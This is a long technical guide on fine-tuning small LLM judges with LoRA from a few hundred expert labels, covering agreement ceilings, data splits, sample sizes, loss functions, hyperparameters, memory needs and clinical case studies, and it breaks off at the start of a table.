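Suppose each expert independently gives the correct verdict on 90% of answers. With only two possible verdicts, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A judge that was always correct would agree with either expert 90% of the time. If half the answers deserve a "pass", kappa is 0.64 between the two experts and 0.80 between the judge and either expert.

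The ceiling against a single rater is therefore 90%, although two raters agree on only 82%. A judge can agree with an expert more often than another expert does, despite the Chrome guide's warning that a judge can't be more aligned than the humans behind it. In *Judge's Verdict*, the human raters had an average kappa of 0.801 with each other, and the model Mixtral 8x22B reached 0.813 with them. The ceiling in the example rises to 97% against a majority vote of three experts, so scores against a majority aren't comparable with scores against one person.

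If two experts agree on a share *a* of binary verdicts, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, so agreement of 70% implies a ceiling of about 82%. This estimate is rough. If the experts agree on 82 of 100 double-labelled items, the interval for their agreement is about 74% to 90%, which puts the ceiling between 85% and 95%.

The formula also assumes that experts make independent errors, but hard items tend to be hard for everyone. Suppose every error comes from a difficult fifth of the answers, on which each expert guesses at random between two labels. Each expert is still right 90% of the time, but two experts now agree on 90% of answers. The formula would give a ceiling of 95% when the real ceiling is still 90%.

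Expert agreement is often lower than in these examples. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) collected ten datasets with several raters per item. Pairs of experts agreed on 66% of comparisons between two chatbot conversations, which had three possible verdicts, and on 69% of ratings of emotional support, which had five possible verdicts.

### Keeping related items on one side of the split

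A random split can overstate how well the judge will grade answers to new questions. If four chatbots answered the question about warfarin and ibuprofen, and three of their answers are in the training set, all marked "fail", the judge could learn that answers to this question fail. It could then grade the fourth correctly whatever it contains. All outputs from one source question or document should therefore go on the same side of the split. A team that uses paraphrases to enlarge its training set should split the data first and paraphrase only the training items. Otherwise a reworded copy of a training item may end up in the held-out set.

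Two experts' labels on the same answer must also be in the same split. If one is in the training set and the other is in the held-out set, a judge can score well by memorising labels. In the example above, a judge that had only memorised the first expert's labels would agree with the second on 82% of answers, exactly as often as a human expert would. Even a very small LoRA adapter has enough capacity to memorise them.

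Related items also carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error for a reading test with several questions on each passage was three times as large once he allowed for the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. If the budget covers 300 labels, answers to 300 different questions give more information than three answers to each of 100.

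### What a held-out set can detect

An accuracy of p measured on n independent items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. At 80% accuracy on 100 items, the standard error is 4 points and the interval is about plus or minus 8 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many items.

Many published checks are smaller than this. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a judge and one annotator agreed on 39 of 50 items, or 78%, with an interval from about 65% to 87%. The Chrome guide recommends a "final exam" of 15 to 20 new items, but the true accuracy of a judge that gets 16 of 20 right could be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Estimates for rare verdicts are even less precise. In the pharmacist's table of 100 answers, the judge caught 15 of the 25 that should have failed, which is 60%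 plus or minus 19 points.

The gain from training is easier to measure if the base model and the fine-tuned judge grade the same items. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, then cancel out. Suppose only the fine-tuned judge is right on 10% of items and only the base model is right on 5%. Their verdicts differ in correctness on 15% of items, and the gain is 5 points. Scoring each item as +1, −1 or 0 gives a variance of just under 0.15, and Miller's formula for the number of items becomes:

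n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 470

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of this size (80% power). If each judge graded a separate set of items, the comparison would take about 900 items per judge.

The same formula gives the smallest gain that a held-out set of a given size can reliably show. It depends on how many items the two judges differ on:

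| Held-out items | 95% interval at 80% accuracy | Smallest gain, if correctness differs on 15% of items | Smallest gain, if it differs on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 11 points | 15 points |
| 200 | ±5.5 | 8 | 11 |
| 300 | ±4.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 470 | ±3.6 | 5 | 7 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 | 3 | 5 |

These gains are measured against the labels, which can be wrong. If a single expert is right 90% of the time, a true gain of 5 points appears as 4, and detecting it takes about 735 items. Most of the LoRA gains that Zangooei and colleagues reported, which ranged from 6 to 22 points of macro-F1, are large enough to detect with a few hundred items. Few teams with 2,000 labels or fewer could confirm a gain of 2 or 3 points.

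With 2,000 labels, a team could train on 1,230 items, use 100 for development and hold out 470. The other 200 labels would be second and third labels for 100 of the held-out items. With 1,000 labels, a team could reasonably use 500 for training, 100 for development, 300 for the held-out set and 100 as second labels. A held-out set of that size can show a gain of about 6 points. With 300 labels, no fixed split works well. Holding out 100 leaves fewer than 200 for training, and can still show only gains of about 11 points or more.

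Trying many adapters on the held-out set and reporting the best one will make luck look like a gain. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can correct for the number of comparisons and calculate sample sizes. It is simpler to choose the adapter on the development set, as with the prompt, and use the held-out set only once.

### Cross-validation and repeated training

Cross-validation lets a team test on every item in a small set. For example, a team could divide 300 items into five parts, keeping related items together, and train five adapters, each on four of the parts. Each adapter then grades the part it wasn't trained on, so the comparison with the base model can use all 300 items instead of 60. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) used five parts in this way with 100 labelled sentences, so each model trained on 80.

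This only partly makes up for a lack of labels. The five adapters share most of their training items, so their errors are related and the usual interval is probably too narrow. The result also describes the training method, not the specific judge that goes into use. That judge is normally a sixth adapter trained on all 300 items, which leaves no unseen items to test it. If the team also chooses its settings on the same five parts, the score will be too high.

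Training also adds random variation, because LoRA starts from random numbers and the examples arrive in random order. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how large this variation is, and averaging the results reduces it. Averaging doesn't make up for a small test set, because every run is tested on the same items. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds and 4 points between different samples of 100 items, averaging five seeds lowers the combined standard deviation only from 4.5 to 4.1 points.

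### Repeatable judges that disagree with people

Running a judge several times costs much less than hiring a second expert, and the Chrome guide recommends checking that repeated runs give identical verdicts. This check is useful for finding faults, but a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small local judges each score 300 answers three times, from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. Although Llama was more repeatable, its correlation with the average score from nine human raters was only 0.275, and Qwen's was only 0.340. Llama also scored answers 23 points too high on average, compared with 10 for Qwen.

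Disagreement among the raters can't explain these low correlations, because the raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, which is unusually high for ratings of open-ended text. All the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model with 124 million parameters, so the correlations may differ for better answers. The 300 answers came from only 100 questions, but Tiwari resampled single answers instead of whole questions, so the reported intervals, such as 0.15 to 0.41 for Llama, are probably too narrow. Even so, the intervals are far below what the high repeatability might suggest.

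### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, to decide whether a judge can stand in for a human rater. It requires at least two human raters who have labelled the same items, and Calderon and colleagues recommend three or more. They found that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

Suppose three pharmacists, A, B and C, have graded the same 100 answers. For each answer, the test compares the judge's verdict and A's verdict with those of B and C. Whichever matches more of them is closer, and a tie counts for both. Say the judge and A tie on 80 answers, the judge is closer on 8 and A is closer on 12. The judge then does at least as well as A on 88% of answers, and A does at least as well as the judge on 92%.

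Because the judge is much cheaper, the test lowers the human figure by an allowance, ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. A paired t-test then checks whether the judge's 88% is significantly above 72%, which is 92% minus 20 points. It is, so the judge wins against A. The test repeats these steps for B and C, corrects for the three comparisons, and passes the judge if it wins against at least half of the raters, here two of the three.

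The result depends heavily on ε. With ε at 0.1, the same judge would not win against A (p is about 0.09). In Calderon and colleagues' data, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. A pass at 0.2 means the judge is not much worse than an expert, given what it saves.

A judge can also pass the test undeservedly when most items have the same score. In one set of summaries, 89% had a majority score of 5 for consistency, so a judge that always answered 5 would pass. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that weights the items so that each score counts equally. Another version, for teams with a single trusted expert, tests whether the judge matches that expert better than less qualified raters do.

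*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item. Each item needs at least three human labels, but they can come from anyone. The test repeatedly draws three labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. To pass, the judge can lower alpha by at most a tenth of its distance from 1, after allowing for sampling error. If the pharmacists' alpha is 0.60, it may fall to 0.56. About 100 items were often enough.

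In their experiments with untrained judges, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed with a standard prompt, and 95 passed with the best of up to five prompting methods. Small open models did worse than the leading commercial ones. Even with the best prompt, Gemma 3 12B passed on 8 of 17 datasets, Qwen3-8B on 4 of 12 and Llama 3.1 8B on 2 of 12. On an image dataset with known correct answers, 8 of the 9 setups at least as accurate as a human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because when people agree that little, even a judge that answers at random can pass.

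Three labels on each of 100 items would take all the labels of a team that can collect only 300, so these tests suit teams that can collect more. Running the base model through the same test needs no extra labels and shows whether the model would have passed without fine-tuning.

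## Training the adapter

Each training example is a prompt whose correct answer is the expert's label. Training measures the probability the judge gives that answer and adjusts the LoRA matrices to raise it. With 500 labels, one run takes minutes. It is harder to get the judge to apply the experts' standard to cases outside those 500.

### Turning a label into a prompt and a target

*Luna-2* (Goel, Dsouza and colleagues, 2026) describes the training procedure for a family of small judges that Galileo AI runs for its customers. Each criterion has a pointwise template that ends by asking for one word, "true" or "false". A labelled item fills the template's slots, and its label becomes the target. The pharmacist's template could ask whether an answer is safe to send. The target for the ibuprofen answer that ignores the patient's warfarin would be "false".

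Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before training, Goel and colleagues check that each target word is a single token in the base model's vocabulary. If it isn't, they use symbols such as 1 and 0 instead. A capital letter or a leading space can change the token, so the check should use the exact text that will follow the prompt. Some models, including Qwen3, can start a reply with a block of reasoning. The prompt has to close that block, or the first token of the reply won't be the verdict.

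The next step is to mask the prompt, so that the judge still receives it but is trained only to predict the answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with its LoRA judges, which find the step where an AI agent went wrong. Without a mask, a one-token verdict after an 800-token prompt would make up only 1/801 of the loss, and the adapter would mostly learn to imitate patients' questions.

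### The loss over the verdict tokens

The judge's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a number called a logit, s. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

P(true) = exp(s_true) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(s) over the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens. But the pharmacist's judge has only two valid answers. Goel and colleagues therefore divide P(true) by P(true) + P(false). Both terms contain 1/Z, which cancels:

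P(true | true or false) = exp(s_true) / (exp(s_true) + exp(s_false))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability this formula assigns to the expert's verdict. Suppose the untrained judge gives the ibuprofen answer logits of 2 for "true" and 1 for "false". Then exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(1) = 2.72, so the probability of "true" is 7.39/10.11, or 73%, and the probability of "false" is 27%. The pharmacist's verdict is "false", so the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The slope of the loss is +0.73 for the "true" logit and −0.73 for the "false" logit, so training lowers the first logit and raises the second. If they move to 0.5 and 2.5, the probability of "false" rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

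This loss puts no direct pressure on tokens outside its restricted formula, although Goel and colleagues write that it encourages the model to give them negligible probability. Suppose the token "The", which is not in the formula, has a logit of 3. After the update above, the judge correctly gives "false" a higher probability than "true", but if it can generate any token, its most likely first word is still "The". A team that trains with the restricted loss must therefore read the verdict by comparing only the tokens in the formula.

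Ordinary cross-entropy over the whole vocabulary does make "The" less likely, because its logit is part of Z. It is the safer choice if anyone might later use the judge to generate text. Small models may fail to generate verdicts in the right format. In *Augur* (2026), a system for rehearsing how people react to product and policy changes, one LoRA recipe raised accuracy by 44 points on Llama-3-8B but lowered it from 46% to 6% on Qwen3-1.7B. The program could not parse 35 of the smaller model's 50 outputs. *Augur* attributes the drop to formatting rather than judgment, but only 3 of the 15 readable outputs were right, so judgment may have suffered too.

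The team can also adjust the cut-off for restricted probabilities. The pharmacist might accept an answer only when the probability of "true" exceeds 80%, since a missed warning does more harm than an unnecessary second look. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one but doesn't calibrate them, although Goel and colleagues call them calibrated. The team should therefore use development labels to check how often verdicts given at 80% are correct.

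If several experts disagree about an item, the training target can be the proportion who gave each verdict instead of a single verdict. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) uses the share of people who answered "yes" as the target probability for "True" and the rest for "False". This has the same effect as keeping each expert's label as a separate training example.

### Graded scores

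On a five-point scale, the same method uses the tokens 1 to 5, but cross-entropy ignores the distance between scores. Suppose the expert scores an answer 1. One judge puts 20% of its probability on 1 and 80% on 2, while another puts 20% on 1 and 80% on 5. Both have a loss of −ln 0.2, or 1.61.

The alternative is to compute the expected score, which is the sum of each score times its probability, and train the judge to minimize its squared distance from the label. The first judge's expected score is 1.8, with a squared error of 0.64, and the second's is 4.2, with a squared error of 10.24. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) compared this loss with cross-entropy by training LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B, with and without written reasoning. The table gives correlations with the reference scores on Feedback Bench, whose items come from the same source as the training data, and the average across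 Feedback Bench and three other test sets.

| What the judge learns to produce | Feedback Bench | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Score as text | 0.890 | 0.488 |
| GPT-4's reasoning, then score as text | 0.872 | 0.557 |
| Expected score, no reasoning | 0.932 | 0.623 |
| Reasoning in the judge's own words, then expected score | 0.931 | 0.650 |

Without reasoning, training with squared error on the expected score raised the average from 0.488 to 0.623. With reasoning, it helped only when the judge trained on reasoning in its own words. With GPT-4's reasoning, the average was 0.556, about the same as the 0.557 for a score read as text. The experiments used about 100,000 labels from GPT-4, so the size of the benefit with 500 expert labels is uncertain, but the change requires no extra resources.

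Some of the benefit comes from how a program reads the score, not from training. For one judge trained with cross-entropy, Chiang and colleagues got an average correlation of 0.521 from the written score and 0.617 from the expected score. *ALMA* (2024) describes a judge tuned on about 4,000 human scores from 0 to 10. Reading a real-valued score from the token probabilities improved its result on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better response, by 17 points. Whole-number scores often tie, which probably explains part of the improvement.

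Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *REAL* that predicting the average label expected for each input, which minimizes squared error, also maximizes linear correlation. That makes squared error a natural choice when the judge's scores will be averaged or ranked. It is less suitable when the team needs an exact category, because an expected score of 3 can mean either a confident 3 or an even split between 1 and 5. On wider scales, a score such as 75 may take several tokens, so Zhang and colleagues suggest compressing the labels to between 0 and 9 for training and converting the predictions back afterwards.

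### Reasoning before the verdict

Prompted judges often do better when they explain an answer's faults before scoring it. Training a judge to do this requires written explanations to train on, but experts usually supply only scores.

Chiang and colleagues first trained a judge on reasoning that GPT-4 had written for each training item, and the judge learned to depend on GPT-4's wording. Its typical error on the training items was 0.12 points when it was given GPT-4's reasoning, but 0.63 when it had to write its own, as any judge must in use. They then had this judge write reasoning for every item, discarded its predicted scores, and paired the reasoning with the original labels. A fresh copy of the base model, trained on these pairs, had an error of 0.45 whether it was given the first judge's reasoning or wrote its own. The average correlation on the test sets rose from 0.556 to 0.650.

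This method is easy to get wrong. When Chiang and colleagues trained on self-written reasoning with ordinary cross-entropy and read the score as text, the correlation was 0.521, below the 0.557 from GPT-4's reasoning. Continuing from the first judge instead of a fresh base model gave 0.515. Reasoning that argues for a high score can also be paired with a low label.

Reinforcement learning does not need reasoning targets. In Zhang and colleagues' *REAL*, the judge writes several explanations for each item, and training favors the ones that bring its expected score closest to the label. With Qwen3-8B, the average correlation was 0.670, compared with 0.631 for Chiang and colleagues' method, but on Feedback Bench it was lower, at 0.920 compared with 0.949. *REAL* trained all the model's weights, not an adapter, on about 100,000 examples with eight data-center GPUs, so its results are weak evidence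 of what 500 labels could achieve.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a reasoning judge needed access to the reasoning of the model whose verdicts it was learning, at least when the judge was then used to train other models. A pharmacist's score doesn't include the reasoning behind it. Asking pharmacists to write a reason for each label would provide this, but would make each label slower and more expensive to collect.

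The Feedback Bench column is the closest match for a judge that will apply one rubric to one kind of text. In that column, reasoning added nothing once the judge learned the expected score (0.931 against 0.932). Reasoning did help on less familiar test sets. A small team should therefore first train the judge on verdicts alone, which also makes it fastest to run.

### Why memorising is the danger

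A label on a five-point scale carries at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so 500 labels carry at most about 1,160 bits. Thinking Machines cite earlier work showing that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter after long training. At that rate, even the 3-million-parameter rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B could store 6 million bits, about 5,000 times the labels' maximum.

A low-rank adapter still has enough capacity when the labels include written reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, the documentation for its training service, suggests having at least as many adapter parameters as target tokens. Five hundred explanations of 200 tokens each total 100,000 tokens, which is well within a rank-1 adapter's capacity. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, found that adapters of rank 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning on a clinical writing task only at 30,000 examples, each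 with about 1,000 output tokens.

Because the adapter has so much spare capacity, a low training loss is no evidence that the judge has learned the standard. Suppose 10% of the pharmacist's labels are slips that nothing in the text predicts. A judge that had learned the true standard perfectly would minimise its loss by giving each correct verdict a probability of 90%, and its average loss would be −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. A training loss far below that means the adapter has memorised some of the mistakes.

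The usual protection against overfitting is to train briefly and stop early. An epoch is one pass through the training examples, and each further epoch increases the risk that the adapter memorises them. A team can save a copy of the adapter, called a checkpoint, every half epoch, measure the loss on the development labels, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss. Accuracy on 100 development items is a poor guide to the best checkpoint, because its standard error is about 4 points. The loss is more sensitive because it also reflects the judge's confidence. A wrong verdict has a loss of 0.9 if the judge gave it a probability of 60%, and 4.6 if it gave it 99%. The development loss can therefore rise while accuracy holds steady, as the judge becomes more confident in its wrong verdicts.

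Dropout, another common protection, sets a random share of the adapter's inputs to zero at each training step so that the adapter can't rely on a few of them. *Auditing Failure Attribution* used 5% dropout for its judges, while Hugging Face, which maintains widely used training software, used none when reproducing the Thinking Machines experiments. Neither source gives a reason to prefer its value for a few hundred labels.

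If the better answer comes first in 60% of the training pairs, a pairwise judge can learn to favor the first position. Including every pair in both orders, with the label switched to match, removes the advantage of doing so. In a pointwise prompt, the team can shuffle reference documents or the list of criteria, but not the turns of a conversation, whose order matters. Zangooei and colleagues trained their pointwise judge on counterfactual pairs as well as single answers. This raised macro-F1 to an average of 90.4% across their six criteria, about 2.5 points above training on single answers alone.

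None of these measures helps if the training, development and held-out sets all contain the same misleading cue. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, LoRA judges based on models of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters found the annotated error in 310 or 311 of 311 held-out records. Before training, they had found it in 5.5% and 51.4%. *Auditing Failure Attribution* then altered the records but left the step containing the error unchanged. The trained judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while the untrained 8-billion-parameter model lost only 4.5. The pharmacist could run a similar check by rewording 30 or so answers without changing their medical content and counting how many verdicts change.

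### Choosing layers, learning rate, batch size and rank

The most thorough guide to LoRA's settings is Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. The company trained Llama and Qwen models with ranks from 1 to 512 and searched in each case for the best learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. The supervised experiments measured log loss, or how well a model predicted the reference text, on collections of instructions and worked reasoning, but did not test judging. A judge's training signal is much noisier because it learns from one target token per example, while those models learned from hundreds or thousands. The settings that worked best are good starting values for a judge, but they still need to be checked on development labels.

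The clearest finding, from Thinking Machines, is that LoRA learns better when it adapts a model's feed-forward layers than when it adapts only the attention layers, even with nearly the same number of trained parameters (0.24 billion for feed-forward at rank 128 and 0.25 billion for attention at rank 256). Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token and hold most of the weights. Adapting all the layers worked about as well as adapting feed-forward alone. The result also held on a small dataset. The original LoRA work recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and Goel and colleagues typically do this, so their judges may have had room to improve.

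LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning (9.8 times in a fit across 14 models). For runs of under about 100 steps, Thinking Machines suggest roughly 15 times, though they call the evidence anecdotal. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* confirmed the factor of about ten on Qwen3-4B with 6,400 examples.

A poorly chosen learning rate can greatly reduce accuracy. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, trained Gemma-3-1B on mathematics problems with batches of 16. Its accuracy was 20.0% at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but 11.2% at a tenth of that rate and 1.5% at ten times it. They also compared standard LoRA with nine newer variants, many of whose inventors had reported large improvements. When they tuned the learning rate for each method, the peak results were all within 1 to 2 percentage points of each other. A team with limited time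 is therefore better off tuning the learning rate than trying the variants.

Batch size is the number of examples used in each training step. On a 10,000-example reasoning dataset, Thinking Machines found that LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as batches grew, and a higher rank did not help. Both methods did best with small batches, and Hugging Face's guide recommends batches of fewer than 32 examples. Larger batches need a higher learning rate. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the best rate rose from 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 16 examples to 1.1 × 10⁻³ with 128.

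Rank had little effect on the best learning rate, which changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. This is because the adapter multiplies BA by α/r. BA is a sum of r matrices, each the product of a column of B and the matching row of A. These matrices all have the same expected change on the first step, so the expected change in their sum, divided by r, is the same at any rank.

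This holds only if α stays fixed. Many teams instead set α to twice the rank. For that convention, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) derive in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* that the best learning rate is proportional to 1/√r, so it halves each time the rank quadruples. Their theory uses a simplified optimizer and one trainable layer, but learning-rate sweeps on several language and image models broadly followed it. A team that moves from rank 16 with α = 32 to rank 64 can keep its learning rate if α stays at 32, but should halve it if α rises to 128.

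### Memory and 4-bit training

Full fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. LoRA needs all 16 only for the adapter's parameters, and the frozen weights take 2 bytes each. LoRA also saves computation. For an N × N matrix, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token, while LoRA with rank r takes 2N² + 6Nr, which is about two thirds as many when r is much smaller than N.

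Four-bit training, often called QLoRA, shrinks the frozen weights further. The software divides them into small blocks, often of 64 weights, and replaces each weight with one of 16 levels, which takes 4 bits. Each block also has a scale factor, which brings the total to about 4.5 bits per weight. To use a block, the software converts it back to 16-bit numbers, does the multiplication and discards the copy. The adapter stays in higher precision. Training the 4-bit weights directly would fail because most updates are much smaller than the gap between levels and would be rounded away.

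These figures give the following approximate memory needs, with an adapter of rank 16 on all layers:

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 64 GB | 480 GB |
| LoRA, 16-bit base model | 8.5 GB | 62 GB |
| LoRA, 4-bit base model | 3 GB | 19 GB |

The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that training keeps for each token. They grow with prompt length and the number of examples processed at once, and 4-bit storage doesn't shrink them. This is one reason measured savings are smaller than those in the table. Chen and colleagues found that full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model used just over twice the memory of LoRA at rank 256.

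Storing the base model in 4-bit form changes it slightly through rounding, and the conversions slow training. The adapter is trained with the rounded weights, so merging it into the original 16-bit weights produces a slightly different judge. The held-out test should therefore use the exact version that will be deployed. A 4-billion-parameter model in 16-bit form fits on a 24 GB graphics card with room for activations, so 4-bit training offers little benefit at that size. For a 30-billion-parameter model, it can make training possible on a single GPU.

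### A starting configuration for 500 labels

The settings below are for a 4-billion-parameter judge with 500 labels for training and 100 for development. The base model, Qwen3.5-4B, is a sensible current choice. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), it scored 81.2 on JudgeBench, a test of pairwise judging, while the 2-billion-parameter version scored 56.5 under the same condition.

| Setting | Starting value | Basis |
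|---|---|---|
| Output | One verdict token, no reasoning | Evidence, from 100,000 GPT-4 labels |
| Prompt | Masked | Convention |
| Loss for pass or fail | Cross-entropy over the two verdict tokens | Convention |
| Loss for scores from 1 to 5 | Squared error on the expected score | Evidence, from 100,000 GPT-4 labels |
| Adapted layers | All attention and feed-forward matrices | Evidence, from tasks other than judging |
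| Rank and α | 16 and 32 | Evidence that rank matters little; exact values are convention |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁴, then 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Evidence, from tasks other than judging |
| Batch size | 16 | Evidence for small batches; exact value is convention |
| Training length | At most 3 epochs, or 96 steps | Convention |
| Checkpoint | Lowest development loss, measured every half epoch | Convention |
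| Dropout | 5% | Convention |
| Learning-rate schedule | Rise over the first 5 steps, then a gradual fall | Convention |
| Base-model precision | 16-bit | Memory arithmetic |

The middle learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴, is ten times a common value for full fine-tuning (2 × 10⁻⁵). Hugging Face's example script also uses 2 × 10⁻⁴. The higher rate is included in case short runs need it. If the best result comes at either end of the range, the team should try another value beyond that end.

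Training on ten examples until the loss is close to zero is a useful check before the first full run. An adapter can easily memorise ten verdicts, so if the loss stays high, the likely cause is a fault in the mask, the target tokens or the learning rate.

Comparing the three learning rates takes little computing time. With prompts of 1,000 tokens, 96 steps of 16 examples process about 1.5 million tokens. LoRA needs roughly four operations per parameter per token, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ in total, which takes about four minutes on a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. Running each learning rate with three random seeds would take about 40 minutes. The team can choose the rate with the lowest average development loss over its seeds, so that one lucky run doesn't determine the choice.

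The number of labels is the least certain part of this configuration. Goel and colleagues write that 2,000 to 5,000 examples are enough for stable performance, but the training sets they describe contain about 30,000 to 100,000. A team with 500 labels can train on 125, 250 and then all 500, and compare the development losses. If the loss is still falling clearly at 500, more labels will probably help more than further changes to the settings.

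## Gains in learning one rubric or one assessor's standard

A few studies have trained small judges in conditions close to the pharmacist's, with a single narrow task, between 64 and about 1,600 graded items, and one rubric or assessor to match. The smallest gain was close to zero, and the largest took a judge from poor agreement to roughly that of an experienced human rater.

### Rating psychological narratives

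The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from clinical psychology. Psychologists sometimes ask people to make up stories about ambiguous pictures, then rate the stories on fixed scales. Siefert, Dauphin and colleagues (2026), in *From free association to free parameters*, trained LoRA judges for two of these 1-to-7 scales. One measures the emotional tone of the relationships in a story, from malevolent to warm, and the other measures emotional investment, or how deeply the characters care about each other. Human raters need months of training to use these scales competently and years to become expert.

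The tone scale had 1,572 narratives for training and 394 for testing, and the investment scale had 1,587 and 399. Most of the narratives were stories that young adults told about a small set of picture cards. Two experts rated about 90% of the narratives, and the label was the average of the experts' ratings. The researchers trained five open models of roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters on each scale. They used settings close to the starting configuration in the previous section (rank 16, α of 32, all attention and feed-forward matrices, three epochs), but with batches of two and a 4-bit base model. Each run took 30 to 45 minutes on one GPU. The trained and untrained models received the same prompt, which included a short version of the rubric.

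Siefert and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from disagreement between raters. An ICC for absolute agreement counts a constant shift between two raters as disagreement, while an ICC for consistency ignores it. An ICC can also describe one rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores, and the ICC for the average is higher. With two raters it equals 2r/(1 + r), where r is the single-rater ICC, so 0.69 becomes 0.82. The table reports the ICC for absolute agreement and a single rater, which is the stricter choice in both respects.

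| Model | Tone, untrained | Tone, trained | Investment, untrained | Investment, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Average of the five ratings | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

The models started far apart, but the choice of base model made little difference to the results after training. Even the 3-billion-parameter Llama came within 0.05 of the best judge on each scale. On tone, OpenChat gained 0.16 and Mistral gained 0.68, and both ended at 0.89. The size of the gain therefore mostly reflects how badly each model applied the short rubric before training.

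Three of the five untrained models did fairly well on tone, perhaps because it resembles ordinary sentiment analysis, as Siefert and colleagues suggest. Investment follows less familiar rules, and no untrained model scored above 0.34 on it.

The averaged judge's typical error fell from 0.66 to 0.29 points on tone and from 1.09 to 0.45 on investment. After training, 97% of its tone ratings and 92% of its investment ratings were within one point of the experts' average. Psychologists who use these scales treat 90% as the target for a human rater. The improvement on investment was 0.64 points. The study's before-and-after table shows 0.94 because it gives the final error as 0.15, which is the average signed difference, in which errors in opposite directions cancel.

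Averaging five trained judges added only 0.02 to the best single judge's ICC on each scale and took about five times the computation. The trained judges had an ICC of 0.89 with one another on tone and 0.88 on investment, so they shared many of their errors. On investment, they agreed with one another more closely than with the experts.

In 13 earlier studies, experienced human raters had a mean average-rater ICC of 0.89 on tone and 0.90 on investment. The averaged judge's figures are 0.95 and 0.92. This doesn't mean that it rates stories better than a psychologist, because the human figures come from other sets of narratives and the judge had the advantage of being compared with an average of experts.

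The researchers split the data randomly by narrative. People usually tell several stories in these studies, so one person's stories probably ended up on both sides of the split, and the same pictures certainly did. The results therefore apply best to new stories that similar people tell about the same pictures. The researchers did fix the number of epochs in advance and did not choose checkpoints, which removes one common way of overfitting to a test set. They did not test smaller training sets or run a large prompted judge on the same narratives.

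This kind of training is most useful when there is far more text than experts can read. Hudson, James and colleagues (*Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, 2026) trained models on 1,876 hospital discharge summaries that clinicians had graded, then applied the models to 107,000 summaries, about 57 times as many.

### Grading summaries of patient records

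Another medical study, with about a tenth as many graded items, found much smaller gains from supervised fine-tuning. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used 200 AI-written summaries of patients' records, 160 for training and development and 40 for testing. Seven physicians graded the summaries on nine attributes, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organization, although not every physician graded every summary.

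They compared the physicians' median scores with the median of seven runs of each judge. Their ICC measures consistency for an average of two raters, so it gives higher values for the same scores than the one in the previous table. The best result, 0.818, corresponds to about 0.69 for a single rater.

| Judge | Prompted only | After supervised fine-tuning | After a further stage of preference training |
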